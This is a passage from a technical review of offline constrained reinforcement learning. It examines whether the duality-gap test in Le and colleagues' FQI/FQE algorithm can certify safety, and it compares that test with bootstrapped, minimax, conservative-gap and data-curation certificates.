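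The mixture is also subject to selection bias. FQI selects policies whose costs look low in the data, and underestimating a policy's constraint cost lowers the multiplier, which makes FQI more likely to select the same policy again in later rounds. If FQE underestimates the cost of π̃ because FQI fitted the noise, D̂ falls and the stopping test becomes stricter, so the bias is harmless for π̃. For the policies in the mixture, the same bias lowers Û and makes the test easier to pass.

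A designer can allow for the selection by requiring the estimate to be below the limit by a set margin. In this example, a margin of 0.082 keeps the probability of accepting a policy that violates the constraint at or below 5% for one policy chosen in advance. A union bound over 100 policies raises the margin to 0.165, so only a policy with an estimate below 0.235 would pass.

The other option is to choose the policy with half of the data and evaluate it with the rest. If the variance of FQE is inversely proportional to the number of records, the standard deviation rises to 0.071. The margin is then 0.116, because only one policy needs checking. In this example, the split gives a smaller margin than the union bound when there are more than five candidates, but the learner has only half the data for finding policies.

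The second half must remain unused until the designer has chosen a policy. If that policy fails the check and the designer tries another, each of the two checks may use only half of the permitted 5%. This raises the margin from 0.116 to 0.139, and every further attempt raises it again.

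## What the experiments show about the gap and its estimates

Le and colleagues tested their algorithm on the grid with holes and on the racing car. In both cases the returned mixture stayed within its limits when they ran it in the simulator. They plotted the estimated gap only for the grid, where it fell quickly towards zero, and did not compare it with the true gap.

### The grid experiment

The grid is an 8 × 8 version of OpenAI's FrozenLake with four actions. The agent had to reach a goal without falling into a hole, and the limit on the constraint cost was 0.1. The dataset had 5,000 trajectories. The constraint held throughout testing, and the main cost converged to that of an online learner trained without constraints.

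Falling into a hole ends the episode before the agent can reach the goal, so a policy that is good at reaching the goal also tends to avoid holes. The learner therefore did not have to sacrifice any performance on the main objective to satisfy the constraint. If FQE had wrongly estimated every constraint cost as zero, the learner would have minimised the main cost alone and probably found an equally safe policy. This makes the experiment a weak test of whether the algorithm can detect a violation.

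The paper gives two conflicting accounts of how the data were generated. In the main text, the behaviour policy follows the shortest path to the goal, with some random suboptimal actions added. In the appendix, it acts at random with probability 0.95 and otherwise follows a trained network. The limit of 0.1 is about 75% of the behaviour policy's constraint cost, so that cost is about 0.13. An agent that moved almost entirely at random would probably fall into holes much more often than a cost of 0.13 implies, so the figure fits the main text better, unless heavy discounting explains the low cost.

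The difference matters for coverage. Under the appendix's description, the behaviour policy takes each of the four actions with probability at least 0.24 in every state, so no policy can choose an action more than about 4.2 times as often. With only 256 state-action pairs, these data would be close to ideal for FQE, although a random walker would still visit squares near the goal less often than those near the start. Under the main text's description, coverage depends on how much randomness Le and colleagues added, which they do not state.

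### Theoretical and actual settings

The experiments used settings far from those in Theorem 4.1. The table compares the two for a threshold of 0.1 on the grid and 10 for the car, which is about 1% of the roughly 1,000 points the car can earn for covering the track. The car's figures also assume a largest constraint cost of 100 and a discount factor of 0.99, because the paper doesn't give a discount factor.

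| | Grid | Racing car |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 30 | 10 |
| Learning rate used | 50 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate from the theorem | 0.0008 | 0.000025 |
| Rounds from the theorem | 1.0 million | 176,000 |

On the grid, the actual learning rate was 60,000 times the theoretical one. At that rate, the theorem guarantees only that the estimated gap will eventually be at most about 3,000, while the true gap cannot exceed 31.

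A short calculation suggests why the grid run converged anyway. Suppose FQI's first policy never falls into a hole and has the lowest possible main cost. Its constraint cost is 0.1 below the limit. The multiplier starts at 15, and with η = 50 a single update with the plus sign reduces it to 0.2. It is practically zero from the third round on, so its average after t rounds is about 15.2/t. The policy is a best response to every multiplier, so the gap is 0.1 times this average, or about 1.52/t. It drops below 0.1 after 16 rounds, compared with a million rounds in the theorem.

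By the same calculation, the minus sign that Le and colleagues print in the update would make the multiplier jump to 29.8 and stay near 30, and the gap would rise from 1.5 towards 3. They report a fast and monotonic decrease in the gap, so the code must have used the plus sign, unless their policies had constraint costs almost exactly at the limit.

The fast convergence provides little information about evaluation error, because in this calculation an FQE that returned zero for every constraint cost would produce exactly the same gap in every round.

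### The racing car experiment

The racing car is a harder test because speed conflicts with both constraints. Le and colleagues collected the data from randomised versions of an agent they had trained online, and used convolutional neural networks for FQI and FQE. The mixture violated the braking limit early on but later met both limits, with a main cost comparable to that of the online agent, which had no constraints.

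In a grid search that trained one policy for each setting of fixed multipliers, only about 10% of the policies met both limits. None did when FQI was replaced with least-squares policy iteration, an older method that uses linear functions. Small changes in the multipliers could change the constraint costs a lot, so adjusting the multipliers during training had a clear practical benefit.

The individual policies in the mixture also almost always met the limits. This is encouraging for a designer who wants to deploy just one, since the guarantee for a mixture does not cover its members. But Le and colleagues found this by running the policies in the simulator, which an offline learner cannot do.

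### FQE against other estimators

In a separate test, Le and colleagues chose one policy for each problem and estimated its constraint cost with FQE and three alternatives. One was per-decision importance sampling, which weights each recorded cost by the probability ratio up to that step. The other two, doubly robust and weighted doubly robust estimation, combine importance weights with a learned model of the environment. For each problem, Le and colleagues drew random subsets of 10% to 100% of the transitions and ran 30 trials at each size.

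On the grid, FQE was about as accurate as the two doubly robust methods, and its estimates approached the true value as the subsets grew. On the racing car it was clearly the most accurate, but the alternatives had particular difficulties there. The evaluated policy was deterministic and the drives lasted up to 469 steps, so hardly any recorded drive matched the policy's actions throughout. Importance sampling therefore typically returned zero, which for a constraint cost would look like perfect safety. Replacing the policy with a slightly random version helped little.

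The doubly robust methods needed a model to predict how the images would change. Le and colleagues compressed each image to 32 numbers and trained a recurrent network on a separate dataset, but its predictions became poor after several steps. *STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025) describes the more general problem that small errors in a learned model accumulate over long horizons. FQE therefore did better on the racing car partly because its competitors were weak in that setting, and although it was the best of the four methods, its error may still be too large for a certificate.

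The spread between trials also understates the uncertainty from having only one dataset. If the subsets were drawn without replacement, all 30 trials at 100% used the same records, and any two subsets at 90% had about nine tenths of their records in common. The spread then shrinks as the subsets grow, even if the full dataset is misleading. Each test also used a single policy, so the results do not show how accurate FQE is for policies that the algorithm selects because their estimated costs are low.

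### Repeated runs and the missing measurements

Two measurements would have tested the stopping rule directly. The first is a comparison of the true gap with the estimated one. This would have taken little compute, because standard methods can calculate every cost and best response almost exactly on a grid with 64 squares and known transition probabilities. The second is how often the test passes for a mixture that violates a limit. Measuring this requires many independent datasets and a full training run on each. If 300 such runs produced no unsafe mixture, one could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 1%.

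*Constrained Offline Policy Optimization* (Polosky, da Silva and colleagues, 2022) came closer to making the second measurement. It compared its own method with Le and colleagues' algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid, using 1,000 trajectories of up to 250 steps from a uniformly random policy. Both methods were run 100 times for each of five limits on the average cost per step, from 0.4 to 0.8, and the paper reported that both satisfied all five. Le and colleagues' algorithm averaged a lower reward, 0.82 per step against 0.90.

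These results do not show that every run was safe. For the older algorithm at the limit of 0.4, Polosky and colleagues report a spread in cost of 0.037, which is twice the standard error. If they calculated the standard error over the 100 runs, the standard deviation between runs was about 0.19. If the costs were also normally distributed around their average of 0.3, about 30% of the runs would have exceeded the limit.

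They also tested a two-legged walking robot with a speed limit. The older algorithm's final cost was 10.4% higher than their own method's. But FQI cannot handle the robot's continuous actions, so they had replaced it with another learning method, and the result is weak evidence about the original combination of FQI and FQE. They do not report the estimated gap for either experiment.

### Later evidence on the accuracy of FQE

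The most relevant later test, which concerns constraint costs, is in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Its method trains one policy for high reward and another for low cost, then chooses between their actions at every step. It rules out actions whose estimated cost exceeds the limit and takes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward. If it rules out every action, it takes the one with the lowest estimated cost.

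The experiments compared value estimates from FQE with the original estimates, which came from training the two policies. Using FQE for the rewards alone worked about as well as the original. Using it for the costs as well made the method overly cautious, because FQE often estimated the cost of every available action to be above the limit. The paper suggests the results differ because reward estimates only have to be in the right order, whereas cost estimates must be accurate enough to compare with a fixed limit. It attributes the caution to estimation error but does not measure that error directly.

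Le and colleagues' algorithm also compares cost estimates with fixed limits, so such overestimates would raise its multipliers and lead to policies that are safe but do worse on the main objective.

*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) warns that a learner that picks actions with low estimated costs favours those whose costs it has underestimated. It proposes training several cost estimators and using an upper confidence bound instead of a single estimate. FQE does not minimise over actions when it evaluates a fixed policy, so this bias affects it only through the choice of policy. That may be one reason the two papers report errors in opposite directions. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, also name biased cost estimates as a cause of constraint violations, although their learner can collect new data.

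FQE can rank policies well and still get their values wrong. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) evaluates four policies for an agent that retrieves documents to help decide whether a health insurer should approve a treatment. FQE estimated their returns as −0.17, −0.34, −2.22 and −2.41. The paper reports that running the policies gave the same order, but the best policy's actual return was positive. Discounting may explain part of the difference, but a similar error in estimating a constraint cost could make a policy that exceeds its limit appear to satisfy it, or the reverse.

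Some practitioners already rely on FQE only for policies that stay close to the data. In *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025), the researchers chose among saved versions of a policy for controlling hospital ventilators. They first kept the 10% whose states and actions most resembled the dataset, then took the one with the highest FQE value. The filter was meant to avoid choosing a policy whose value FQE had overestimated. A constrained learner could apply the same filter to its stored policies before picking one to deploy.

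### A method without off-policy evaluation

Chemingui and colleagues' method, O3SRL, does not use FQE. In the main experiments, it chooses among five fixed multipliers between 0 and 5. After every ten training steps, a bandit algorithm called EXP3 updates the probability of choosing each multiplier. EXP3 requires a value only for the multiplier just tried. Training stops after 100,000 steps.

On eight simulated robot tasks with a strict cost limit, O3SRL was the only one of nine methods whose average cost was within the limit on every task. But at least one individual training run exceeded the limit. On the DroneRun task, the mean cost over three runs was 0.68 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Costs cannot be negative, so these figures are only possible if two runs had a cost of about zero and the third had a cost of about twice the limit. A user who trained only once could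 have received that third policy, and O3SRL computes no gap or other number that might have helped them detect the violation.

The method also depends on the largest multiplier it may choose. When Chemingui and colleagues reduced this maximum from 5 to 2, the policies exceeded the cost limit on five of the eight tasks, and on DroneCircle the cost was 13 times the limit. This is what a multiplier budget that is too small looks like in practice, and the duality gap cannot reveal that problem either. The researchers found that 5 worked well by running the trained policies in the simulator. They object to fixed multipliers because choosing one usually requires such tests, but the same objection applies to the maximum.

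O3SRL does not entirely remove the need for value estimates either. Its convergence theorem assumes that the offline learning routine provides an estimate of each new policy's value that is correct on average, and getting such an estimate from fixed data is the problem of off-policy evaluation. The theorem applies to the average of all the policies, but the practical version of O3SRL returns only the last one.

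### Whether evaluation errors compound over the rounds

The structure of Le and colleagues' algorithm suggests that its off-policy evaluation errors do not grow exponentially with the number of rounds. Every run of FQE starts from a new random function and uses the original records, so an error in one round does not enter the next round's estimates. Averaging the stored estimates for the mixture adds no error either, regardless of the number of rounds. Chemingui and colleagues justify avoiding off-policy evaluation by arguing that its errors can grow exponentially with the number of rounds, but they give no derivation and did not test Le and colleagues' algorithm in their experiments.

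Errors can still affect later rounds through the multipliers, but this effect is bounded too. Let zₜ be the true excess of policy πₜ over the limits and ẑₜ its estimate. For any fixed multipliers λ within the budget, the no-regret property gives

average of λ · ẑₜ ≤ (average of λₜ · ẑₜ) + R,

where R is the regret bound from the convergence proof. Replacing ẑₜ by zₜ changes each side by at most Bε_FQE, so

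average of λ · zₜ ≤ (average of λₜ · zₜ) + R + 2Bε_FQE.

With a budget of 30 and an evaluation error of 0.01, the extra term is 0.6. That is large for a cost between 0 and 1, but it does not grow with the number of rounds.

The argument requires ε_FQE to cover every policy that the algorithm evaluates, and more rounds give the learner more chances to find a policy for which FQE's estimate is badly wrong. The error can also grow exponentially within a single run of FQE, as in the two-state example, where each regression multiplied it by 1.14. Running the game for fewer rounds would not reduce that error, because it grows with the number of regressions.

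## Other ways to certify a policy from data

A small duality gap computed from exact values is enough to establish convergence, near-optimality and, given a large enough budget, safety. When the values are estimated, the gap is a reasonable guide only to convergence, but a designer can check safety and near-optimality separately. Safety is easier to check because it depends only on the policy in hand, while near-optimality also depends on how low the cost of every other policy could be.

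### Upper bounds on constraint costs

To check a limit, the designer needs a number G⁺(π) that is at least as large as the true constraint cost G(π) with probability 1 − δ. The policy passes if G⁺(π) ≤ τ. This check uses no multipliers or best response, so a failed FQI search cannot affect it. In the two-policy example, policy B, whose constraint cost is 0, would pass even though its main cost is 0.4 above the optimum. With several constraints, each bound can use an equal share of δ.

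One way to get G⁺ from FQE is the bootstrap, which Hao and colleagues (2021) apply in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*. The designer draws trajectories from the dataset with replacement to make a new dataset of the same size, then runs FQE on it for the same policy. After a few hundred repetitions, the spread of the new estimates around the original estimate approximates the spread of the original estimate around the true value. Suppose FQE estimates a constraint cost of 0.32, and 5% of the repeated estimates fall below 0.26. FQE then has about a 5% chance of underestimating the cost by more than 0.06, so the 95% upper bound is 0.38, just below a limit of 0.4. Drawing whole trajectories is safer than drawing single transitions because the steps of one drive are not independent.

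For one racing car policy, 200 repetitions with two constraints and 100 regressions per run require 40,000 regressions, the same number as 50 rounds of the original algorithm. This much computation is practical for a finished policy but not for every policy in every round.

The bootstrap measures only the noise from a finite sample. It assumes that FQE would be right with enough data, which requires coverage and a suitable function class. In the combination lock, if no recorded attempt reaches the hazard, no resampled one does either, so the upper bound is also zero. An error from running too few regressions also recurs in every bootstrap repetition.

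The bootstrap also does not correct for choosing the policy with the same data used to evaluate it, so the final check should use held-out data. In *Policy Certificates*, Dann, Li and colleagues (2019) note that batch evaluation methods generally have this weakness.

Jiang and Huang (2020) deal with bias from poor coverage in *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization*. The upper end of their interval is the maximum of M(w, π, f) over f, which is the bound on constraint costs described earlier with Hong and Tewari's method. The lower end is the minimum over f, under the same realizability assumption. The designer searches for one set of weights that makes the upper end as low as possible and another that makes the lower end as high as possible.

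The two-state example, where FQE diverges, shows the benefit. The candidate functions assign 1 + θ to state 1 and 1 + 2θ to state 2, the true constraint cost is 1, and γ is 0.95. With weights w₁ and w₂ on the two states,

M = 0.05 + θ (0.1 + 0.45w₁ − 0.05w₂).

If both weights are 1 and θ can be anything between −1 and 1, dividing by 1 − γ gives an interval from −9 to 11. With w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2, the terms in θ cancel and both ends equal the correct value, 1. The method therefore needs only realizability, while FQE needs completeness. If coverage is poor, no weights can make the terms cancel, and the interval stays wide. For the combination lock, it runs from 0 to about 2.5.

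A second version fixes f and varies the weights. It is valid if the set of weights contains the true density ratio, even if no candidate f is correct. Both versions need an allowance for sampling error, and neither is valid if the set of weights excludes the true density ratio and no candidate f is correct.

### A conservative gap

To certify near-optimality, the designer can replace each half of the gap by a bound on the safe side:

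Γ⁺ = U⁺(π) − D⁻(λ),

where U⁺(π) is an upper confidence bound on the upper value and D⁻(λ) is a number known to lie at or below the lower value D(λ). The estimated gap lacks the second property, since its lower estimate comes from a policy that may not be the best response. Whenever both bounds hold, the true gap is at most Γ⁺, and every conclusion from the exact case applies with Γ⁺ in place of Γ.

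The upper half is straightforward: U⁺(π) = C⁺(π) + B · v⁺(π), from upper bounds on the main cost and on the largest excess. A designer who checks the limits separately can even leave out the penalty. By weak duality,

C(π) − C* ≤ C⁺(π) − D⁻(λ) for any nonnegative multipliers λ,

so the budget B no longer affects the result.

For the lower half, recall that D(λ) is the lowest cost of an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the cost c + λ · g, minus the constant λ · τ. Let T be the Bellman optimality operator for this cost and Q* its fixed point. Any function Q with Q ≤ TQ at every state and action is a lower bound on Q*. The reason is that T preserves order: raising the values of the next states can only raise the result. Applying T to both sides repeatedly gives

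Q ≤ TQ ≤ T²Q ≤ …,

and this sequence converges to Q*. The average of min over a of Q(x₀, a) over the starting states, minus λ · τ, is therefore a valid D⁻(λ). If costs are nonnegative, Q = 0 always qualifies, although it gives a weak bound.

Subtracting a large enough constant corrects a function that slightly violates the inequality. If Q ≤ TQ + ε everywhere, then Q − ε/(1 − γ) satisfies the inequality, because subtracting a constant k from Q lowers TQ by only γk. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, subtracting 0.1 is enough.

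*Strongly-Polynomial Time and Validation Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (Ju and Lan, 2024) poses the search for the best such bound as an optimisation problem. It maximises the average of v(x) over the starting states, subject to v ≤ Tv, where v is a function of the state alone. Without regularisation, this is a classical linear program whose solution is the optimal cost, so the bound is tight when the transition probabilities are known.

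An offline learner does not have access to T. In a small problem, it can build Q from a table. For each state-action pair, it adds the estimated cost to the discounted estimate for the next state, then subtracts a margin for estimation error. The margin grows as the number of records falls. If a pair has no records, Q must take the lowest value that the cost range allows.

In this example, policies A and B from the two-policy example are the two actions in a problem with one decision. Costs lie between 0 and 1, and the dataset has 10,000 records of policy B. The designer wants to know how far policy B's main cost could be above the optimum. The true difference is 0.4. The table uses the multiplier that gives the highest lower bound and a margin of √(ln(100)/2n) on each estimated cost. Each margin fails with a probability of at most 1%.

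| Records of policy A | Lower bound D⁻ | Certified excess cost of policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.585 | 0.415 |
| 1,000 | 0.571 | 0.429 |
| 100 | 0.520 | 0.480 |
| 10 | 0.227 | 0.773 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is never below 0.4, so missing data cannot make policy B look better than it is. If the designer requires an excess of at most 0.5, policy B passes with 100 records of policy A and fails with 10. The multiplier can depend on the data here because the margins apply directly to the costs and therefore cover all multipliers at once.

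Gaps in the data loosen the bounds more over long horizons. Suppose the last state of the combination lock holds a single reward of 1 instead of a hazard, and the designer knows only that rewards are at most 1 per step. The calculation that gave an upper bound of 2.5 on the constraint cost now gives a lower bound of −2.5 on the main cost, while the optimal cost is −0.135.

Even an optimal policy can fail this test. In the earlier problem with 10,000 records of the best action and none of the other, the unrecorded action might have a main cost and a constraint cost of zero. The lower bound is therefore 0, and the certified excess of the optimal policy is about 1. Data that cover an optimal policy can be enough to find it, as Hong and Tewari show, but proving that no other policy is better requires data on the alternatives or an assumption about them. A designer can also make a weaker claim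 by taking the minimum in T only over actions with enough records. The certificate then compares the policy with the best policy that uses only those actions, and in this example the certified excess drops almost to zero.

With neural networks and continuous states, one cannot check Q ≤ TQ at every state. The function that FQI returns approximates Q* with errors in both directions, so it is not a lower bound on Q*. A valid bound needs an assumption about the states between the recorded ones, such as a limit on how fast costs can change.

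### Policy certificates in online learning

Dann and colleagues combine an upper and a lower bound in this way for a learner that can collect new data. Before each episode, their algorithm outputs the policy it is about to use and two certificates: an interval for the policy's expected return and an upper bound on how far that return falls short of the optimum. With probability at least 1 − δ, all certificates in all episodes are correct. Dann and colleagues also limit either how often the certificates may be large or their total size, because a learner could otherwise meet this guarantee by always reporting the largest possible shortfall.

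For problems with a finite number of states, the ORLC algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from past episodes and works backwards from the last step. In terms of costs, it computes a lower bound on the optimal cost and an upper bound on the current policy's cost, with margins that shrink as a state-action pair is visited more often. The certificate is the difference between the two bounds. Bounding the optimal return by off-policy evaluation instead could require evaluating every policy, and the number of policies is exponential.

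For S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the number of episodes with a certificate above ε is at most of order SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε, up to logarithmic factors. For small ε, no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than logarithmic factors.

These certificates narrow because the learner explores. ORLC chooses the action whose cost could be lowest, which favors actions with few visits and wide margins, and trying one of them narrows its margin. An offline learner can compute the same kind of bounds, but it cannot collect more data to narrow them.

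Dann and colleagues tested a second algorithm in a simulation. It is designed for problems whose rewards and transitions depend on observed background information, such as a customer's details. They changed the distribution of this information halfway through the four million episodes. The policy's true shortfall and its certificate both jumped, and the correlation between them was 0.94. A user who could not see the true shortfall could have noticed the problem from the certificate. The certificates concern expected return without constraints, so a constrained learner would also need bounds on G(π).

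### The advantage gap function

Ju and Lan propose a different stopping test for unconstrained problems. For a policy π, let Vᵖ(x) be its expected cost from state x. Without regularisation, the advantage gap function is

h(x) = Vᵖ(x) − min over a of Qᵖ(x, a),

the most the policy could save in state x by changing its current action and then continuing as before. Ju and Lan prove that

h(x) ≤ Vᵖ(x) − V*(x) ≤ max over x′ of h(x′) / (1 − γ),

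where V* is the optimal cost. The upper bound follows from the Bellman inequality above. Applying T to Vᵖ gives Vᵖ − h, so Vᵖ exceeds TVᵖ by at most the largest value of h. Lowering Vᵖ by that value divided by 1 − γ therefore produces a valid lower bound on V*.

This test could add a missing check to the algorithm of Le and colleagues, which never measures the best-response error ε_BR. FQE already produces π̃'s Q-functions for the main cost and each constraint cost. Adding the constraint Q-functions, weighted by λ̂, to the main-cost Q-function gives π̃'s Q-function for the combined cost, and hence an estimate of h, without another regression. If FQE were exact, ε_BR would be at most the largest h divided by 1 − γ. In the single-decision version of the two-policy example, where γ is 0, suppose FQI returns policy B for a multiplier of 0.9. Policy B's Lagrangian value is 0.64 and policy A's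 is 0.54, so h is 0.10, which equals ε_BR.

FQE errors can make this estimate useless over long horizons. If the combined Q-function is off by up to 0.01, h is off by up to 0.02, and for γ = 0.99 the bound is off by up to 2. The maximum also covers every state and action, including those with little data, where FQE extrapolates.

Ju and Lan tested their bounds on a 20 × 20 grid with traps and a target. They used 50 to 250 additional samples to estimate the final policy's cost and a lower bound on the optimal cost, and averaged the results over ten runs.

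| Discount factor | True cost of the final policy | Estimated cost | Estimated lower bound on the optimal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.17 | 5.16 | 4.83 |
| 0.95 | 7.63 | 7.62 | 6.60 |
| 0.99 | 25.04 | 23.33 | 7.30 |

The distance between the last two columns grows from 0.33 to 16. Ju and Lan recommend relying only on the policy's estimated cost when γ is close to 1 and this distance is large. But the estimated cost has no confidence margin and is not an upper bound, since at γ = 0.99 it is 1.7 below the true cost. The lower bound in this experiment is a tighter variant that can overestimate the optimal cost, although Ju and Lan did not see this in their tests.

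The final check is "offline" in the sense that it takes place after training. It still runs the chosen policy in a simulator to draw new samples, which a learner with only a fixed dataset cannot do.

### Certifying the data instead of the policy

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, certify the training data. Their method selects trajectories that are probably safe and trains a policy to imitate them (behaviour cloning). A labeller compares pairs of short clips and marks which is safer, and for 200 whole trajectories records whether the total cost exceeded the limit, so the method does not need a cost for every transition. In the experiments, the benchmark's cost function supplied these labels.

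A network trained on the comparisons assigns a safety value to each state, and a trajectory's score is the average value of its states. The 200 labels then determine the minimum score. The procedure starts with the top 15% of trajectories and tests whether more than a fraction α of them could be unsafe. If the test rules this out, the procedure lowers the threshold and tests again, stopping at the first failure. Haroon and Fleming set α to 0.25 and the error probability δ to 0.1. About 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories fall in the top 15%, and in a large dataset the first test succeeds only if at most 4 of those 30 are unsafe.

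The procedure issues a wrong certificate with probability at most δ. To certify a bad selection, it must wrongly accept the first bad threshold it reaches, which happens with probability at most δ, so the bound does not require every test to be correct. The proof requires no assumptions about coverage, Bellman completeness or the quality of the scores. If the scores are poor, the procedure usually issues no certificate.

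A certificate can still be unreliable when the procedure rarely issues one. On the PointGoal2 task, even the best-scoring trajectories were too often unsafe. In 6,000 simulated draws of the labels, the procedure issued 283 certificates, all of them wrong. Because these were under 5% of the draws, the guarantee still held. On PointGoal1, about two thirds of the draws led to a certificate, and about 7% of those certificates were wrong. Haroon and Fleming therefore suggest reporting, with each certificate, an estimate of how often the procedure would issue one.

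The learned policies kept their average cost within the limit on twelve of fifteen simulated robot tasks, while policies that imitated all the data did so on two. The procedure certified the data on only four tasks and used a cautious selection without a certificate on the rest. Imitating only trajectories known to be safe also kept the average cost within the limit on twelve tasks, but it requires a label for every trajectory.

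That last result shows that safe data do not guarantee a safe policy, since on the other three tasks the policies exceeded the limit although their training data contained no unsafe trajectory. With Haroon and Fleming's own method, 14.5% of the trajectories selected for the Swimmer task were unsafe, well below α, but the resulting policy had a cost of 59 against a limit of 20. A policy that copies actions imperfectly can reach states that the selected trajectories never visit.

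Haroon and Fleming state a bound that connects the data to the policy:

cost of the learned policy ≤ cost of the policy behind the selected data + 2T²c_max ε.

T is the number of steps, c_max is the largest cost of one step, and ε is the average difference between the action probabilities of the two policies. The factor T² arises because the policy can make a mistake at any of T steps and then incur extra costs for up to T more. With 1,000 steps, a largest cost of 1 and an ε of 0.001, the last term is 2,000, twice the highest possible total cost. Reducing it to 5 would require an ε of 0.0000025. The first term also needs a certificate for the average cost of the selection, which is harder to obtain than one for the unsafe fraction. With 200 labels, the average cost was certified only on PointGoal1, in 5% to 8% of draws. Haroon and Fleming acknowledge that the bound is far too loose to certify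 a policy.

They also ran each finished policy for 2,000 new episodes and computed an upper confidence bound on its expected cost. On ten of the fifteen tasks, all five training runs passed. On PointCircle1, with a limit of 25, three of the five policies had costs between 4.7 and 7.3, and the other two had costs of 27.6 and 59.1. The size and unsafe fraction of the selected data were only weakly related to such differences, so the designer could not have identified the two policies that exceeded the limit without running them. These trials need no assumptions about coverage or function classes, but they run the policy on the system before anyone knows whether it is safe.

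The table compares these methods with the estimated gap. Every bound that uses a sample also requires either a policy independent of that sample or an argument that covers every policy the learner might have chosen.

| Method | What it bounds | Main assumptions | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated gap of Le and colleagues | Distance from equilibrium in the estimated game | FQI finds the best response; accurate FQE is also needed for claims about the true game | Fixed dataset |
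| Bootstrapped FQE | Constraint cost of one policy | Coverage of that policy, Bellman completeness, a large sample | Fixed dataset |
| Minimax value interval | Constraint cost of one policy | A class with the true Q-function or the true density ratio, plus an allowance for sampling error | Fixed dataset |
| Conservative gap | Cost above the optimum, and violation if the budget is large enough | Valid bounds on both halves; coverage affects only how tight they are | Fixed dataset |
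| Policy certificates of Dann and colleagues | Return of the next policy and its distance from the optimum | Finite states and actions; linear dependence on any background information | New episodes during learning |
| Advantage gap of Ju and Lan | Cost above the optimum from every state | Accurate Q-values for all states and actions | New samples during or after learning |
| Certified Safety Curation of Haroon and Fleming | Unsafe fraction of the training data | Randomly chosen trajectories with correct labels | Fixed dataset, clip comparisons and 200 labels |
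| Trial episodes | Expected cost of one policy | Independent episodes and a known cost range | New episodes with the finished policy |
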